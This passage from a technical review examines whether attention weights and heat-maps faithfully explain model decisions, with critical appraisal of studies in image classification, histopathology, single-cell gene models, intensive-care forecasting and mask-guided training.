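Butler and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they treated attention heads as the features. They switched off random sets of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded its accuracy on history questions from MMLU. The model answered new questions more accurately when they used ProxySPEX, rather than a linear surrogate, to choose which heads to keep. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a larger share of the effects in deeper layers. This fits the earlier finding that removing heads one at a time understates how much a model depends on them together.

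## How do attention-based explanations fare in medicine, biology and forecasting?

A heat-map can pass a deletion test and still not help the people who look at it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied this with 180 volunteers who had no background in computer vision or deep learning. To separate usefulness from faithfulness, they chose image classification, where earlier studies had found that attention agrees with feature importance.

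### Do heat-maps help people judge a model?

The volunteers had to judge VGG-16, an image network that identified bird species in photographs. Akula and Zhu assigned them at random to nine groups, or about 20 people per group. Everyone first saw a set of images with the model's predictions. Five groups also saw heat-maps, made with CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP or SmoothGrad. Three groups saw other kinds of explanation:

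- TCAV shows how much a concept, such as stripes, matters for a class.
- CEM shows which features have to be present or absent for the prediction.
- CVE shows how the image would have to change for the model to choose another class.

The ninth group saw no explanations. All participants then predicted whether the model would be right on further images. Akula and Zhu measured how often people correctly predicted the model's successes and how often they correctly predicted its failures, and combined the two rates into a reliance score.

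The heat-map groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations in trust or reliance. The TCAV and CVE groups did significantly better than the heat-map groups. The paper gives figures for satisfaction but not for these comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the heat-maps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. Their ratings of how well they understood the explanations did not differ significantly.

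In another experiment, participants compared the reliability of three networks of different quality, using images that all three had classified correctly. Again, participants did no better with heat-maps than without any explanation.

The paper's title is stronger than its experiments can support. VGG-16 has no attention weights, and Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any map that highlights parts of an image. Their results count equally against LIME and LRP, two of the usual replacements for attention. They took the agreement between attention and importance from earlier work and did not measure it in this model. With about 20 people per group, the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit.

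The result is still plausible, because a heat-map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch on a bird's head could mean the model used the colour of the feathers or the shape of the beak, and the two possibilities would lead to different guesses about the next photograph.

### Attention as a map of a tumour

Pathologists can at least compare a heat-map with tissue they know how to read. A scanned tissue slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into patches, often more than 10,000. The training data usually has one label per slide, such as "tumour", and none for the patches. Learning from such labels is called multiple instance learning.

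*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most common designs. In AttnMIL, a network turns each patch into a vector, a single attention head averages the vectors, and a small network predicts the slide's label from the average. TransMIL puts the patch vectors through a two-layer transformer, so patches exchange information before the prediction. With either design, most studies explain a prediction by colouring each patch by its attention.

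AttnMIL closely resembles the one-layer text model of Lopardo and colleagues, and its heat-maps likewise don't show whether a patch counts for or against the label.

Hense and colleagues give the example of a slide of a head and neck tumour, for which a model wrongly predicted that the patient had no HPV infection. The attention map didn't explain the mistake. A signed map made with LRP showed evidence for an infection along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. A pathologist then found a high density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, at the border, which is a known but not universal sign of HPV. The model had therefore detected a relevant feature, but the evidence from inside the tumour outweighed it, which is useful to know when debugging.

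Tumour-free slides cause a different problem. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) compared attention maps with maps of each patch's estimated tumour probability, using parts of five slides from CAMELYON-16, a tumour-detection dataset. On slides without a tumour, the attention maps always had strong false-positive regions, most of which the probability maps correctly showed as negative. Five slides are few, and the comparison was visual, but the way people draw these maps makes the problem likely. The usual formula rescales the weights within each slide:

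$$a_k' = \frac{a_k - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

The most attended patch therefore always gets the brightest colour. On a slide with 10,000 patches, the average weight is 0.0001. If the weights range only from 0.00009 to 0.00011, attention is almost uniform, but the map still runs from 0 to 1.

The dark areas of an attention map can mislead too. Suppose 50 patches share 40 per cent of the attention and the other 9,950 share 60 per cent. Each of the 50 has over 130 times the weight of each other patch, so the rest of the slide looks irrelevant, although it has most of the weight in the average. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) concludes that attention maps do not faithfully represent how such models decide.

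There is also favourable evidence, mostly from experts looking at the maps. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists reviewed attention maps and confirmed that the highlighted regions were broadly consistent with tumour tissue. The paper calls this qualitative evidence, not pixel-level validation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the review measures plausibility. Such a review can still catch errors, since finding the brightest patches on a staining artefact is a good reason to test the model further. But bright patches on the tumour don't rule out that the model also uses artefacts elsewhere.

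Testing faithfulness by removing patches one at a time takes thousands of runs per slide, so Hense and colleagues adapted LRP to these models. Their version treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does for text. They report that it was more faithful than earlier methods, including attention, on four datasets for tumour detection, disease subtyping and biomarker prediction. The advantage was largest for transformers that predict biomarkers. This makes sense because a slide can contain evidence both for and against a biomarker, which unsigned weights can't separate, and a transformer mixes information from the patches before it pools them. An attention map is more likely to be faithful in tumour detection with AttnMIL, where the main question is whether a tumour is present and each weight belongs to one patch.

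Researchers use these maps to discover new signs of disease in tissue as well as to check models, so errors could end up in the medical literature. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, March 2026), from the same group, says that the validity of the maps "has barely been investigated". *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a good heatmap doesn't show how a model combines evidence from different regions, and proposes measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches decision rules that people can read.

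### Attention between genes

In single-cell biology, some researchers treat attention as evidence about the cell as well as the model. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on the gene activity of millions of cells, with genes as tokens. Strong attention from one gene to another can suggest that one regulates the other, but does not establish it.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this with experiments in which biologists silenced one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed in activity. If attention reflects regulation, the silenced gene should have high attention scores with the genes that changed. The table gives the AUROC for predicting those genes in two human cell lines, K562 and RPE1, using scores from Geneformer.

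| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the target gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, mean activity and dropout rate of the target gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562, a model trained on 30 million cells did no better than a simple correlation calculated from one dataset. In the third row, a gene's variance predicted the results much better than attention did, even though it is the same whichever other gene the biologists silenced and so contains no information about which gene regulates which. This is probably because genes with variable activity are more likely to change in any experiment.

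In RPE1 cells, attention clearly beat correlation across more than 1,000 silenced genes, but adding attention to the three simple properties improved the prediction by only 0.0001. Kendiukhov concludes that attention tracks those properties better than correlation does in these cells, but adds no information about particular pairs. When biologists activated genes in K562 instead of silencing them, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

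Attention did better against lists of known relations. In layer 15 of Geneformer, it predicted the pairs in TRRUST, a database of regulators and their target genes, with an AUROC of 0.75. The earliest layer agreed better with known contacts between proteins. Kendiukhov found a robust signal for individual pairs for 7 of 18 regulators. The weights therefore contain some biological information, but it is unclear how much of it goes beyond general gene activity, because the paper's figures conflict. In K562, attention lost about 76 per cent of its above-chance agreement with TRRUST after a correction for gene activity, but according to the discussion section, 97 per cent of the signal survives such a correction.

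Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 of 324 heads that best matched TRRUST, which lowered the AUROC on the silencing data from 0.704 to 0.701. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov takes this as causal evidence that the "regulatory" heads don't matter for the predictions, but the test may have been unable to show that they do. The original 0.704 is the score of the attention weights in layer 13. If the modified models' scores also came from layer 13, changes in later layers could not affect them, and the heads that match TRRUST tend to be in late layers. The paper reports exactly 0.704 after switching off all the heads in layer 14, and again after switching off the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15, as we would expect if the scores came from layer 13.

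The comparison with simple gene properties doesn't have this problem and is the stronger result. But Kendiukhov acknowledges that it lacks a positive control, because no known method recovers causal gene pairs at this scale. Without one, we can't tell whether the test would detect regulation if attention contained it.

Perhaps these models have learned little about gene regulation. If so, no way of reading the weights could reveal much about it. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) looked for regulatory knowledge in the vectors that pass between the layers of Geneformer and scGPT, and found little there either. Kendiukhov suggests that the training objective is responsible, since a model can predict gene activity well by learning which genes are active together, without learning why.

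### Forecasts in intensive care

In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) report a much better result for attention. CVTA forecasts irregular measurements, such as the blood values and vital signs of intensive-care patients. For each variable, it stores the last value, the time since that measurement and the recent slope. One attention head averages over the last values and another over the slopes. CVTA passes the two results through a small feed-forward network and a linear layer, then adds them to the last value of the variable it is predicting.

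Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the attention weights with the erasure method of Serrano and Smith. On PhysioNet, a dataset with 37 variables, the mean squared error was about 0.002 before erasure. Erasing the three largest weights raised it by 0.0417, while erasing the three smallest lowered it by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

The test shows that the model depends heavily on the variables with the most attention. The model's design helps because no earlier layer has mixed the variables, so each weight belongs to one variable. It also does little computation between the average and the forecast. Serrano and Smith likewise found that attention ranked importance best in models without an encoder. Geneformer's scores, by contrast, come from deep inside an 18-layer network.

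But comparing the top three variables with the bottom three is an easy test to pass. In one of Joshi and Hauskrecht's examples, the three largest weights sum to 0.50 and the eight largest to 0.77. If the other 29 variables share the remaining 0.23, the three smallest weights can't sum to more than 0.024. Removing half the weight from an average will usually change it more than removing a fortieth, even if the weights rank importance badly. A harder test would also erase random variables and variables ranked by gradients, as Serrano and Smith did, but Joshi and Hauskrecht report neither comparison.

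The test also doesn't support every use of the weights. In the published example, a patient's lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, rose from 16.96 to 22.42, and CVTA predicted 21.33. Its largest weights were on bicarbonate (0.22), lactate (0.17) and breathing rate (0.11). Joshi and Hauskrecht explain these weights by the body's response to acid in the blood.

However, CVTA calculates its weights only from the variable to be predicted, the time since each measurement, how far ahead it forecasts, and whether earlier measurements exist. The weights don't depend on the measured values, so a healthy patient with measurements at the same times would get the same heat-map. The weights may reflect a general relation between bicarbonate and lactate, but they can't be a response to this patient's acidosis.

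The heat-map also understates the role of lactate. The last lactate value goes straight into the forecast and supplies 16.96 of its total of 21.33, while the attention branches add 4.37. Lactate's weight of 0.17 is its share of that smaller part. Like the tumour maps, the weights have no sign, so they don't show whether bicarbonate raised or lowered the forecast.

### Training a model to have a better map

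Instead of looking for models whose maps happen to be good, we can train a model to produce them. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, did this for images, using masks that outline the object in each training image. Their heat-maps come from Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal feature maps according to the gradient of the class score. So although they call the maps "attention", they are not attention weights, even in the transformers they tested. The training loss is

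$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,(\beta - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the average heat inside the mask and $\beta$ the average heat outside it. Hundal and colleagues trained six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. For comparison, they trained the same networks with less accurate target regions from CLIP, a general image model.

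With the masks, the maps overlapped with the true regions by 34 to 43 per cent on the ultrasound scans and by 67 to 81 per cent on the pets and flowers. With the CLIP regions, the overlap was at most 13 per cent. An improvement is unsurprising because the loss rewards something close to overlap.

The faithfulness test is more informative because the loss doesn't directly reward faithfulness. Hundal and colleagues blacked out pixels, starting with the hottest, and tracked the model's confidence. They also restored the pixels in the same order, starting from a black image. The area under the confidence curve was 39 per cent smaller for removal and 35 per cent larger for insertion than with the CLIP-trained networks. Both differences indicate greater faithfulness. They report similar trends against networks trained without any target regions.

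This shows that the new maps pick out pixels that matter more to their own networks, but not that the networks have changed what they rely on. A map that covers the whole bird or flower will do well on any competent classifier, because blacking out the object removes most of the evidence. One could check whether the networks have changed by blacking out the same regions in the images given to an ordinary network. If its confidence fell just as fast, the training would have improved the map more than the model.

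The accuracy figures give some reason to suspect this. On the pet images, a vision transformer trained with masks had an overlap of 80 per cent and an accuracy of 85.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent and 85.9 per cent when it was trained with the CLIP regions. As in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, training moved the map a long way but hardly changed accuracy. Once a developer has trained a map to lie on the right region, the map's position is no longer independent evidence that the model uses that region.
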